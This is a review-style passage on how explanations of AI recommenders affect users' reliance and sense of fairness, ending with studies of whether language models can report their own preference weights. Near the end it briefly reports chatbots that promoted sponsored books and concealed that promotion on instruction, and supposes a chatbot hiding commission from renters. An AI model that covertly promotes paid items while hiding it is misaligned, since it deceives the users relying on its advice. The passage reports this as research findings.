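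Highlighting gender does not ensure that people can tell good advice from bad. *It's only fair when I think it's fair* (Zipperling, Deck and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues in which explanations highlighted either gender-related or task-relevant words in applicants' profiles. Highlighted gender words made people think the AI was less fair, and those who thought it less fair overrode it more often. But the explanations did not help them single out wrong recommendations to override, and some of the overrides made the final decisions less fair. When the explanations highlighted only task-relevant words, people relied on the AI in ways that reinforced stereotypes.

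### A chart of the model's bias

The explanations discussed so far show what drove a recommendation, so users have to infer any bias themselves. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a chart that showed the bias directly. Their 48 US participants, half Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole to convicted offenders after seeing each offender's photograph, demographic details and criminal record.

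The position of a dashed red line on the chart shows the size of the model's overall racial bias and which group it disadvantages. Horizontal bars show how much each attribute contributes to the bias. A pop-up note on each bar describes the bias's "downstream" effect on people.

The researchers define bias as a difference in the reliability of the model's advice to deny parole. Suppose 70% of the white candidates whom a model would keep in prison go on to reoffend, but only 50% of the Black candidates. The bias is 20 percentage points. To find how much of it comes from one attribute, such as the number of previous crimes, they propose shuffling that attribute's values among the candidates and measuring the bias again:

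contribution of an attribute = bias of the model − average bias after shuffling the attribute

If shuffling the values for previous crimes among people reduces the bias from 20 points to 8, that attribute contributes 12 points. A bar showing this contribution tells users that an apparently neutral attribute adds to the racial gap, so it could expose a proxy for race that an ordinary chart of weights would not reveal.

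The researchers had no access to the commercial system behind their data, so they generated the charts from random numbers instead of applying this method to a real model. Half the charts showed high bias and half showed low. The researchers also set the AI's recommendations so that it was right exactly half the time for every combination of race and sex. The charts were therefore unrelated to the quality of the advice.

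Pilot participants with no experience of the charts understood the direction and size of the overall bias and what each attribute contributed to it. They struggled with the downstream effect, which would connect the bias with a decision about a particular person. The researchers added a short introductory video. In the main experiment, participants identified the size of the bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. Daish and colleagues call this a high degree of understanding, but participants misread the direction, the most basic thing on the chart, 40% of the time.

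Each participant made parole decisions in three conditions: alone, with the AI's recommendation, and with both the recommendation and the chart. The researchers measured fairness as the gap between a participant's accuracy for the two groups, regardless of which group had the lower accuracy. The gaps shrank at each step, but participants also made twice as many decisions at each step, which weakens the evidence that the chart helped.

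| | Decisions per person | Accuracy gap by sex | Accuracy gap by race | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 24.5 points | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| With AI advice | 16 | 17.2 points | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| With AI advice and chart | 32 | 11.0 points | 11.1 points | 14 points |

The last column is the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time about both men and women. If she judges four men and four women, one extra mistake about the women creates a gap of 25 points, compared with about 6 points if she makes 32 decisions. The gaps in the experiment follow the pattern expected from chance alone and are slightly smaller.

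Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation they ran beforehand that the different numbers of decisions would not distort their results, but this is hard to reconcile with the table. The gap between men and women also shrank as much as the gap between races, which is suspicious because the charts covered only racial bias. Separately, they are inconsistent about what the chart added, describing the gain in fairness over AI advice without a chart as marginal in the abstract and significant in the conclusion.

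Overall accuracy stayed between 59% and 60% in all three conditions. Participants' decisions to deny parole were right more often with the chart (63%) than with advice alone (53%) or no AI (45%), but this improvement, too, may come from the number of denials. Exactly half the candidates in every condition had reoffended, so anyone who is right 60% of the time must be right in more than half of her denials. The average could be as low as 45% only because the researchers calculated the figure separately for each participant, and someone who denies parole once or twice in eight decisions can easily score zero.

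Calibrated reliance can also be calculated from the published averages, because the AI was right half the time. Participants agreed with it in 58.9% of cases without the chart and 56.6% with it. Combined with their accuracy, these rates imply that they followed right advice 68% of the time without the chart and 66% with it, and wrong advice 49% of the time without it and 47% with it. With the chart, participants followed the AI very slightly less often, but they were no better at choosing when to follow it. Since the charts were random, nobody could have done better by reading them. A more informative test would compare how often participants followed the AI after a high-bias chart and after a low-bias one.

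Participants also rated the decision tool as less usable with the chart. Their usability ratings averaged 75.8 out of 100 when they worked alone, 72.8 with AI advice and 65.2 with the chart.

### When the user's own standard differs

Users who learn from an explanation that a recommender weighs gender will object only if they mind it doing so. Zipperling and colleagues studied what happens when people's own decisions are biased too. They ran one experiment on credit and another on parole, with 140 participants in each. In the credit experiment, participants judged ten applicants, deciding on each one alone and then again after seeing the AI's recommendation. One version of the AI accepted 60% of men and 20% of women, and the other accepted 40% of both. Both versions were right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw a global explanation, which showed how much each attribute counted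 in the AI's recommendations overall.

People overrode the AI less and rated it as fairer when its acceptance rates for men and women were close to their own. The researchers conclude that users will make unfair decisions even with a fair system's advice if their own bias differs from the system's.

Part of the result on overrides follows from arithmetic. If the AI accepts one woman in five and a participant initially accepts four, they must disagree about at least three of the five, so the participant has more advice to override. The researchers counted an override whenever the final decision differed from the AI's, even if the participant had only kept their first choice.

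The comparison also mixes bias with general strictness. A participant who would accept 80% of both men and women is as even-handed as an AI that accepts 40% of both, but their acceptance rates are far apart. Zipperling and colleagues separately tested how closely participants matched the AI in the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates, and found no significant effect on overrides in either experiment. Participants may have overridden the AI because it was too harsh or too lenient for them.

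The global explanations increased overrides in the credit experiment but not in the parole experiment, and did not change how fair people thought the AI was in either experiment. The analysis pools results for the AI that discriminated and the one that did not, so it doesn't show whether people reacted to gender in particular. The researchers chose not to analyse accuracy, so the extra overrides could have been corrections or mistakes.

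### Choosing not to see the explanation

Most of these experiments showed participants the explanation whether or not they wanted it. Real lenders and employers may put it behind a link, and Chan's experiment tested whether people would ask for it. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation.

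Financial incentives widened the difference. Altiorem reports that some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others earned $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to ask for the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The prediction helped them earn the bonus, while the explanation might have shown that they were earning it through discrimination.

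Participants could have skipped the explanation to save time, or because they thought it wouldn't help. To check, Chan planned a version that left out race and gender and instead told participants whether each borrower's phone number was odd or even. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that the difference between the two pay schemes almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones. Chan found that it also shrank when participants expected a purely financial explanation. People who only wanted to save time would have skipped those explanations just as often. Chan calls the behaviour wilful ignorance, because participants who don't know that the AI penalises women can follow it and still think of themselves as fair.

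Participants did not accept ignorance as an excuse from others. In a later part of the experiment, they could pay a small amount to cut the bonus of someone who had followed the AI's recommendation. According to Altiorem, they penalized people 51% more for having chosen not to find out whether race and gender had influenced the risk rating.

Because of this avoidance, the loan officers and hiring managers with the strongest reason to follow a profitable but discriminatory recommender are the least likely to open an optional explanation that would expose it. An employer could display the explanation automatically, but participants in the study by Spillner and colleagues hardly read the explanations they were shown. It could also stop tying bonuses to repayment alone, or give the explanations to an auditor who earns nothing from the loans.

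People also undervalue explanations when they have no reason to avoid what an explanation might reveal. In a second experiment, described by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, participants saw a loan that the AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay for an explanation that would reveal whether this was the reason. They then learned, free of charge, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

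This information made the explanation more valuable. If the explanation showed that the gap was the reason for the label, participants would know that the AI had misread the gap and that they should discount its advice. Otherwise, the certificate gave them no reason to doubt the label. Such an explanation could improve calibrated reliance because the user knows something about the case that the AI doesn't. Yet participants offered 25.6% less for it than before, apparently because they felt they already knew enough. Their offers rose (by 23.7%) only when the researchers took them through the reasoning step by step.

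## Why users call explanations vague and ask for numbers

People who read an explanation often find it too vague to use, and some ask for exact weights. No published study appears to have collected users' comments on a message about a mismatch between a recommender's weights and their own. The closest evidence is people's comments on explanations of advertisements, songs, research papers and income predictions.

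### What people found vague

Eslami, Krishna Kumaran and colleagues (2018) interviewed 32 people from the San Francisco area for *Communicating Algorithmic Process in Online Behavioral Advertising*, chosen to roughly match the US population in age, education, income and other characteristics. Participants looked at ads on their own phones and laptops, and at the short notes some advertisers attach to explain why a person is seeing an ad. In a typical note, the advertiser said it had inferred the person's interests from their browsing, but didn't name the interests or the sites.

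| Reaction | Participants (of 32) |
|---|---|
| Already knew that such notes existed | 5 |
| Were confused by vague notes | 20 |
| Preferred notes with specific information | 22 |
| Disliked notes with only a weak link to who they were | 24 |
| Felt that advertisers were vague on purpose | 6 |
| Found vague notes creepy | 7 |
| Found it creepy to read which exact products they had viewed | 4 |

These are counts of people who expressed a view in an interview, so the others did not necessarily disagree.

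Participants mostly complained that the notes didn't relate to the particular ad or to them. One objected that a note described how the company targets every ad but "doesn't tell you why it's that specific ad". Another wanted to know which searches had led to the ad. Both wanted a local explanation, of why they were shown that ad, rather than the global explanation they had received of how targeting works in general.

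Few participants seem to have wanted numbers. They were satisfied with a note that listed an inferred interest in personal finance, an age range and a location. When the interviewers asked whether they also wanted to know which pages or clicks had led to the inference, participants said they had enough information.

The six who suspected deliberate vagueness had some grounds for suspicion. Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* summarises an audit which found that Facebook's ad explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. The auditors warned that an advertiser could hide a sensitive targeting criterion behind a common one. Similarly, a housing site could truthfully say that price affects the ranking without mentioning commission. Companies could also write better explanations than they do. In *What Twitter Knows*, participants rated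 the researchers' ad explanations as significantly more useful than Twitter's.

A vague explanation also lets users invent reasons why the system is right. Eslami and colleagues showed 32 participants the interests that Facebook had inferred about them, and 23 tried to justify inferences that were wrong. One man at first could not think why Facebook had listed Minneapolis, then suggested it was because he liked Prince, who came from there. A renter who reads only that a ranking "may not match your priorities" could similarly think of a reason why the top flat suits her.

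### Explanations that are specific but too simple

People can find an explanation inadequate even when it names a particular attribute. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, gave 17 people with no computer science background a playlist of up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper. They varied how sound and how complete the explanations were. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, which is close to what "faithful" means in this report, and complete if it covers the whole system.

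The recommender chose songs by combining 100 decision trees, each a set of rules about features such as tempo, energy and loudness. In the least sound version, the explanation replaced these with a single rule about one feature. One participant who kept reading about loudness said, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that". The three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations came from participants who saw this version. "Our ranking favours low prices" is a similar simplification if the ranking also depends on ten other things, and a renter may disbelieve it for the same reason.

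Three of the four people who scored highest on understanding the recommender had received explanations that were both highly sound (accurate) and highly complete. Kulesza and colleagues had expected moderate levels of both to work best, but most people in that group scored near the bottom, as did people who got accurate details about the song choices but little about the rest of the system. Participants in the two groups with the soundest explanations expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others (7.0 times per person, compared with 3.3). Accurate detail can therefore leave people with more questions, unless they can also see how it fits into the system.

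Each group had only four or five members, and the researchers measured understanding, not whether people chose better music. Still, two observations are relevant to weight displays. Although every participant had a full list of the information the recommender used, each assumed at some point that it used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. And of the 13 people who saw the system's confidence in each song as a percentage, only two mentioned it, once each, so showing people a number does not guarantee that they will take an interest in it.

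### Who asks for the weights

The clearest requests for weights appear in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023). The study's 26 participants thought aloud while using an AI's predictions, either to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or to guess someone's profession from an online biography. In interviews afterwards, 20 people suggested improvements. Some wanted to know how much weight the model gave each attribute in general, though the researchers don't report how many. One of them said they would discount the demographic attributes in the explanations if they knew the model was biased overall, which is how a bias message is supposed to work, though this is a single comment.

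These participants were more technical than typical users. Nearly three-quarters had often used AI or machine learning tools or considered themselves experts, and many were engineers, data scientists or researchers. Eslami's participants, who included a hair stylist and a mechanic, were content with the names of the factors. The demand for exact weights may be strongest among people who already know what weights are, but the two studies involved very different tasks, so expertise may not explain the difference.

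Much of the research on explanations has the same problem. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 124 papers that tested explanations of recommendations on users, and found that the participants often did not represent the people who use such systems.

### Why the direction of a bias is not enough

Users have a good reason to ask for numbers, even if they can't always say what it is. The renter in the two-flat example gives price a weight of 0.4 and commute a weight of 0.6, so flat B suits her better. Suppose she reads, "This site gives more weight to low prices than you do." The message is true whether the site's price weight is 0.5 or 0.7, so she can't tell from it how much the site's weight differs from hers.

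| Site's weights (price, commute) | Flat A's score | Flat B's score | Site recommends | Renter should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 7.2 | 5.9 | A | Reject it |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | B | Accept it |

Whether she distrusts each site's first choice because of the message or ignores the message, she will be right about one site and wrong about the other. She needs to know how far each site leans towards price.

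The size of a site's bias is easier to grasp in euros and minutes. Flat A costs €400 a month less than flat B but adds 50 minutes to the commute, or 12.5 minutes for every €100 saved. If €100 of rent and ten minutes of travel each count as one point, the renter's own weights mean she would accept about 7 extra minutes to save €100. The first site's weights, 0.5 for rent and 0.5 for travel, correspond to 10 minutes, and the second site's weights, 0.7 and 0.3, to about 23. Both sites give rent more weight than she does, but only the second exceeds 12.5 minutes and so scores flat A above flat B.

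Knowing the direction of the bias helps somewhat. If a site gives price more weight than the renter does but still ranks the closer, more expensive flat first, she can safely prefer it to the cheaper one. If the ranking is a weighted sum of price and commute, she can also rule out every flat in a long list that is cheaper and further away than the site's first choice. Any flat that suits her better must be closer to work and more expensive. She learns from the message where to look, but not whether she would gain enough to make looking worthwhile.

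When the site recommends flat A, knowing only the direction of the difference in weights doesn't tell a renter whether flat A is better for her. A different renter, who gives price a weight of 0.6, would read the same true message on the site with a price weight of 0.7, but for her flat A is better, by 6.6 to 6.2.

Even if she knew the site's exact weights, she would not know in advance which recommendations to reject, because the answer changes from one pair of flats to the next. Suppose flat D scores 8 for price and 4 for commute, and flat E scores 4 and 7. The site with equal weights, which was right about flats A and B, now recommends D by 6.0 to 5.5. Under the first renter's own weights, E scores higher, but only by 5.8 to 5.6. She would lose 0.2 points by choosing D, compared with 1.4 by choosing flat A over flat B. A bias of a given size can do no harm, a little harm or a lot, depending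 on the options.

### What else a short message leaves out

A renter who reads "Our ranking leans towards low prices over short commutes" lacks several things besides the size of the tilt. Each of them could be filled by a different sentence:

| What is missing | What she can't work out | A sentence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The scale | How the ranking trades rent against travel time | "€100 off the rent counts as much as 23 minutes less travel" |
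| Her own priorities | Whether the ranking leans further towards price than she does | "Your answers suggest that you would trade €100 for about 7 minutes" |
| This flat | Whether the tilt put flat A first | "If price and commute counted equally, flat B would be first" |
| Advice | What to do next | "Sort the listings by commute and look at the first ten" |

Notes that didn't explain the particular ad on the screen confused many of Eslami's participants. *Input or Output* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence that explaining the particular recommendation matters more than adding detail. The study's system recommended tweets to researchers based on interests extracted from the researchers' own publications and tweets. The 31 participants rated explanations at three levels of detail. The simplest highlighted the matching interest in the tweet and gave an overall similarity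 score. The next was a grid of scores for how closely each of the person's interests matched each keyword in the tweet. The most detailed was a flowchart of the algorithm with a worked example that did not use the person's own data.

Participants rated how well each explanation helped them judge whether the recommendations matched their interests. The grid scored 4.13 out of 5, the simple version 3.90 and the flowchart 3.39. Some said the grid had helped them find the errors behind unwanted tweets. They found the numbers that connected a particular tweet with their own interests most useful. The flowchart contained more information about the system, but it was the same for every tweet. Some of its text was also too small to read, which may have lowered its rating.

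The comparison with the user's own priorities raises another difficulty because the site has to reveal what it has inferred about her. In the advertising study, participants wrote explanations for ads that they had targeted at people like themselves. One participant selected his audience by age, musical taste, income and whether they rented their home, but left income and renting out of his explanation. He knew that an advertiser might have this information but did not want to read it. A renter may also not want to read a message that begins with what the site thinks she can afford.

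Even when given numbers, some people use only their direction. *Comparables XAI* (2026) studied an AI that estimates house prices from similar homes and adjusts for the differences between them. One participant checked whether each adjustment went in a sensible direction, then followed the AI's price. Another did better by noticing that the AI's predictions for the similar homes had all been lower than their actual prices, and estimated a higher price than the AI did. Comparing predicted and actual prices showed the direction and rough size of the AI's error, without anyone having to interpret a weight.

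### An account of the system or of one item

Eslami's participants wanted explanations of individual ads, while some of Chen's wanted to know how the model worked overall. In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues compared both kinds of explanation in a system that recommends computer science papers. The global explanation listed the terms that counted most in the whole feed, and the local one listed two to four terms that had led the system to recommend a particular paper.

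In the first study, 30 computer science researchers tried to make a feed as relevant as possible. Nine said they forgot the local explanations or rarely used them, but only one said this about the global explanation. This may be partly because the layout drew attention to the global explanation. Four said the global explanation helped them avoid unintended bias towards certain authors or topics. One of them noticed from it that the system was favouring a particular author, and reduced that author's importance. Two others found local explanations useful when an unexpected paper turned out to be interesting.

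This is some of the best evidence that a list of the attributes a recommender uses can reveal bias to the people it affects. The researchers could decide at once that an author's name counted for too much, even without knowing the scale, because they saw it near the top and hadn't asked for it. A renter could object to commission in the same way, but not to price.

People who had both explanations were more confident that they could say how the system should improve than people who had only one, but the difference was not statistically significant after Radensky and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. A second study, also with 30 researchers, did not confirm the difference. It also found no significant difference in how accurately people identified irrelevant recommendations or predicted which relevant paper the system would wrongly rank last. People with both explanations took longer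 on one of the two topics. Participants in both studies always had at least one explanation, so neither study shows whether explanations are better than none.

### When users want more detail

Surprise at the result also affects whether people ask for an explanation. Penn State's *To explain or not?* describes an experiment, published in the April 2026 issue of *Computers in Human Behavior*, in which 227 single people in the US used a dating site the researchers had invented. Participants read that the site normally generated five "Top Picks", then saw two, five or ten.

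Participants who got the expected five trusted the system without an explanation. Those who got ten trusted it more if they received a simple explanation for the difference. Those who got only two needed a more detailed explanation. The announcement doesn't include effect sizes.

The surprise in this experiment was obvious, but a renter who asks a biased housing site for five flats and gets five plausible ones has no reason to be surprised, even if the site's priorities are very different from hers. If people want details mainly when a result disappoints them, they will seldom ask about a well-hidden bias. The researchers also measured trust, but an explanation that restores trust in a biased recommender leaves the user worse off.

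Interest in explanations also varies between people. In Eslami's study, the 5 people who often found online ads useful and the 8 who rarely did had little interest in why they were seeing them. The first group would look at a product they liked anyway, and the second ignored ads altogether. The 19 in the middle found the explanations more informative. Renters who already tend to accept the top flat, or to distrust every listing site, may be just as hard to interest in explanations.

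More detail can also backfire. Eslami and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kizilcec of students whose work was graded with the help of an algorithm. Some students learned nothing about the algorithm, while others learned that it existed and saw their raw grades. Both groups were confused and trusted the grading less. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026), a small UK study of a chatbot that recommends laptops, the feature meant to make the chatbot transparent caused the most severe usability problem. Participants found some features only after a moderator prompted them.

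### Whether people benefit from the details they prefer

Chen and colleagues could compare which explanations people liked with how well they performed. Participants judged 16 cases alone and later again with the AI, which was correct on 10 of them. For half the cases, they saw a feature-based explanation, shown as bars or coloured words. For the other half, they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

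| | Correct about income | Correct about profession |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With AI and feature-based explanations | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With AI and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Eleven participants preferred the feature-based explanations, 10 preferred the similar cases and 5 had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred feature-based explanations had made better decisions with similar cases.

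Seven out of 11 is weak evidence that people prefer the less helpful kind of explanation. If the two kinds were equally good, there would still be about a 27% chance that seven or more of the 11 would do better with similar cases. Each person also judged only eight cases with each kind. People who liked feature-based explanations said these were easy to take in and showed where to look, which may be why they preferred them. The similar cases took more effort, and thinking harder may improve people's decisions but make the task less enjoyable.

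Participants also found it hard to judge how much a feature should contribute. One agreed that age affected a person's income but was surprised by how much weight the AI gave it. Another thought occupation should have counted for more. Neither could say what the right amount would be. Such objections led some participants to reject correct predictions. In 95 cases, a participant whose first answer was right saw a feature-based explanation of a correct prediction. Participants switched to the wrong answer in 6 of these cases, mostly after disagreeing with a detail such as a weight. No one switched in the 88 comparable cases where the explanation showed similar examples instead.

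The numbers are small, but a renter would face the same danger. Suppose she thinks price should count for 40% and learns that the site uses 50%. She may reject flat B because she disagrees with the site's weights, even though it is the right flat for her. Someone who asks for exact numbers needs to be able to tell an important difference from a trivial one.

The similar cases helped mainly by giving people an obvious warning. When participants saw that the AI had been wrong about both cases, they looked for reasons to reject its advice, and they were often right to reject it. A housing site can't give this warning, because a listing doesn't come with a true answer for each renter. The larger experiment by Casolin and colleagues also didn't find a clear advantage for examples. People who saw them switched to correct advice more often than people who saw feature-based explanations, but they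 also switched to incorrect advice more often.

People don't always prefer more detail. Guesmi's participants rated the most detailed explanations lowest for helping them judge recommendations quickly (3.11 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for the simplest), and their overall satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the three levels of detail. More detail can also worsen people's performance, as it did when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people a pricing model's coefficients.

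Chen and colleagues suggest starting with an explanation in words and offering precise figures to people who ask. People usually know which of two attributes matters more to them, even if they can't put a number on the difference, so words fit the way they reason. But many users will read only the words, and the same words can describe a harmless bias or a harmful one. A site could avoid this problem by opening with a concrete sentence such as "we treat €100 off the rent as worth 23 minutes of extra travel". This is as precise as a pair of weights, and a renter can compare it with her own feelings about commuting without any arithmetic. No study described here has tested such a sentence.

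### What EU law requires platforms to disclose

European law requires online platforms to explain their recommenders, but not to disclose exact weights. Since February 2024, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act has required every online platform that uses a recommender, apart from small companies, to set out its "main parameters" in the terms and conditions, in plain and intelligible language. The platform must name at least the most important criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance.

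An older law, Regulation 2019/1150, protects businesses that sell through platforms, such as hotels on a booking site. Article 5 requires platforms to tell these businesses which main parameters determine their ranking and why some count more than others. Search engines must publish a similar description. If businesses can pay to improve their position, both must explain how payment affects the ranking. Companies do not have to disclose their algorithms, or any information that would be reasonably certain to help someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

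The regulation has applied since July 2020, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it, saying that newer laws cover much of the same material. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to the repeal. Article 27 belongs to a separate law, so the repeal would not affect it. The 2019 directive that requires marketplaces to disclose paid rankings also requires them to tell consumers the main ranking parameters and their relative importance.

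A housing site could arguably satisfy the rule on relative importance by writing, "Price counts most, followed by commute, because most renters search by budget." That sentence would be true whether the price weight was 0.51 or 0.7, but flat B ranks first at 0.51 and flat A ranks first at 0.7. The site could also legally add the figure.

One argument for withholding the exact weights is that landlords who knew them could adjust their listings to climb the ranking without offering better flats. This argument is strongest for signals that are easy to fake, such as keywords in a description, and weaker for rent and commute, since a landlord who lowers the rent to rank higher also makes the flat cheaper.

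Where companies disclose information matters as much as what they disclose. Yuan Sun, who led the dating-site study, argues that companies can't absolve themselves by putting information in their terms and conditions. Most participants in the Danish hotel experiment did not take in a general statement directly above the search results. Even fewer people are likely to find one in a contract they accepted when they opened their account.

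## Whether a language model can report its own weights truthfully

A sentence such as "we treat €100 off the rent as worth 23 minutes of extra travel" helps a renter only if it is true. If a housing site ranks flats by a weighted sum, outsiders may be able to check its weights. When the site publishes the ratings and score of each flat, two flats are enough to work out two weights:

9 × price weight + 3 × commute weight = 7.2

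5 × price weight + 8 × commute weight = 5.9

The only solution is a weight of 0.7 for price and 0.3 for commute. We can then use a third flat to test whether anything else affects the score. Flat C, rated 2 for price and 9 for commute, should score 4.1. If the site gives it 4.6, the extra 0.5 must come from something the site hasn't listed, such as commission.

A chatbot doesn't publish scores. It will give a renter a set of weights if she asks, but she can't tell whether they match how it picks flats.

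### Estimating weights from choices

To measure the weights behind a model's choices, researchers invent pairs of options, set the attributes at random, and ask the model to pick one from each pair, thousands of times over. They then fit a regression, which finds the weights that best account for the picks. For two flats, a common version is:

log-odds of picking the first flat = price weight × its lead on price + commute weight × its lead on commute

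Suppose a chatbot picks the flat with a one-point lead on price 67% of the time when the commutes are equal, and the flat with a one-point lead on commute 57% of the time when the prices are equal. These rates correspond to weights of 0.7 for price and 0.3 for commute, measured in log-odds. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of picking the first flat divided by the chance of picking the second, so 0 means 50%. If flat A leads flat B by 4 points on price and trails by 5 on commute, the log-odds are 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.3, and the chatbot should pick A about 79% of the time. A site that used the same weights in a fixed formula would pick A every time.

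The attributes have to vary at random because they are correlated in real listings. In Lo's New York sample, rent and travel time to Midtown had a correlation of −0.42, so expensive flats tended to be central. A model that keeps picking expensive central flats might be favouring short commutes or treating high rent as a sign of quality. Lo had a similar problem when comparing renters whose priorities, budgets and workplaces all differed. The models seemed to ignore the renters' priorities, but Lo withdrew that reading after a second test, which changed only the sentence about priorities, showed a large response.

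The method also needs far more choices than a renter could collect. If the chatbot picks the cheaper flat in 67 of 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 76%, and the price weight from 0.3 to 1.2.

### Weights in dollars

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* applies this method to twelve language models. In each trial, a model recommended one of five invented hotels, all described as four-star and near the city centre, so a hotel picked at random would have a 20% chance. The researchers estimated how much each attribute changed a hotel's chance of being recommended, averaged over random values of everything else. One extra dollar on the nightly price changed that chance by about a quarter of a percentage point, and they divided the other effects by this amount to express them in dollars.

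| Change to a hotel | Effect on its chance of being recommended | Equivalent price cut per night |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 points | $126 |
| Price of $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 points | |
| Eco-certification | +11.6 points | $46 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 points | $33 |
| First in the list instead of later | +2.9 points | $12 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 points | $6 |
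| Part of a chain | −1.8 points | −$7 |
| Management replies to reviews | No detectable effect | |

The dollar values are averages over the price range. Raising the price from $129 to $189 lowered a hotel's chance of being chosen by 21.4 points, while the next $60 lowered it by only 8.7, partly because the chance was already lower at $189. The certificate would be worth $33 at the first rate and $80 at the second.

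The weights also depended on who was asking. The certificate was worth $65 a night when the request came from a couple who cared about sustainability, and $37 when it came from a family on a budget. Both would probably want this difference, but it means a chatbot would need to show each user different weights.

The differences between models are harder to defend. The certificate raised a hotel's chance by 0.2 points with one model and 29.9 with another. The order of the list had little effect with most models, but with Gemini 2.0 Flash the first hotel had an advantage of about 26 points, although its position had nothing to do with its quality. If a booking site changed the model behind its chatbot, an earlier statement about the chatbot's priorities could become badly wrong.

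The audit covers only how an assistant chooses among five given hotels, not how it finds hotels. Two of the three researchers work for a travel and hospitality company, which paid for the computing.

### Asking the model instead

Asking a model for its weights would be much easier. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers are accurate. The main difficulty is that a model can often guess its weights. If it reports favouring high ceilings when choosing a condo, it may be right only because most people like high ceilings and its choices reflect that.

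The researchers therefore gave two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 shoppers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always buying a condo. Each shopper had five weights drawn at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained the models on 50 choices by each shopper, without including the weights in the training examples.

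Next, the models made 50 new choices for each shopper, and the researchers used a regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. In separate conversations, the models considered similar choices but reported only how heavily they weighed each attribute. They couldn't look back at their own choices to work out the weights.

Finally, the researchers trained the models to report weights by showing them the right answers for half of the shoppers. They tested the models on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated.

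| Compared with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights set by the researchers | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports by the original models, which had not seen the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights, so guessing can't explain the later results.

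A correlation of 0.54 still leaves a lot of error. If weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100, someone who guesses zero every time will typically be off by 58 points. Reports that correlate with the true weights at 0.54 reduce the typical error to about 49 points, and a correlation of 0.75 reduces it to about 38. A renter could use such a report to spot a strong preference, but not to tell a price weight of 0.5 from one of 0.6.

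The models may be somewhat better at reporting their weights than the figures suggest. The researchers estimated each shopper's five weights from only 50 choices, so the estimates contain errors, and even a perfect report would have had a correlation below 1. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is also only about 0.80. So when a renter compares the weights a chatbot reports with the weights she believes she has, both sets are approximate.

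In a third experiment, the models chose for 100 new shoppers whose preferences they had never been trained on, which is closer to what a real chatbot would have to do. Training on reporting again raised the correlation, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But guesswork is harder to rule out here, because common sense about what people want in a cereal could shape both the choices and the reports. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale.

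None of these models had been told to hide anything. In the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, chatbots promoted sponsored books and followed an instruction to conceal the promotion. A company could instruct its chatbot to leave out commission when a renter asks for its weights, and the model's ability to report them accurately would then not help her.

### Whether it matters how the model knows

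A model may report the right weights without examining how it makes decisions. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on Macbeth's choices may also have trained it to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly. The model would then be recalling that description, as a person might say "I'm a light sleeper" without checking how she slept last night.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeat this caveat and argue that the evidence for introspection in language models is weak in general. To count a report as introspection, they require that it depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input alone, and that the model represent those states as its own. They credit the study of random weights with strong controls against guessing from the input, but argue that such controls can't show that the model represents the states as its own.

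In one of Singh and colleagues' own experiments, four models had to detect whether researchers had tampered directly with their internal activity. The models often reported tampering when the researchers had only written a strange prompt, even when told to distinguish the two. They seem to have noticed that something was unusual without being able to tell what. None of the experiments tested reports of attribute weights, so the results don't show that those reports are inaccurate.

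Whether a model recalls its weights or works them out matters to a renter who only wants the right number when something changes and a recalled answer could be out of date. Suppose a chatbot has learned to report weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the company then adds an instruction to favour certain landlords. A model that could examine what drove its latest choice might report the new influence, but one that recalls a stored answer would still report 0.7 and 0.3. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test a change of this kind. Until someone does, the safest course is to re-estimate the weights from the model's choices whenever the model or its instructions change.

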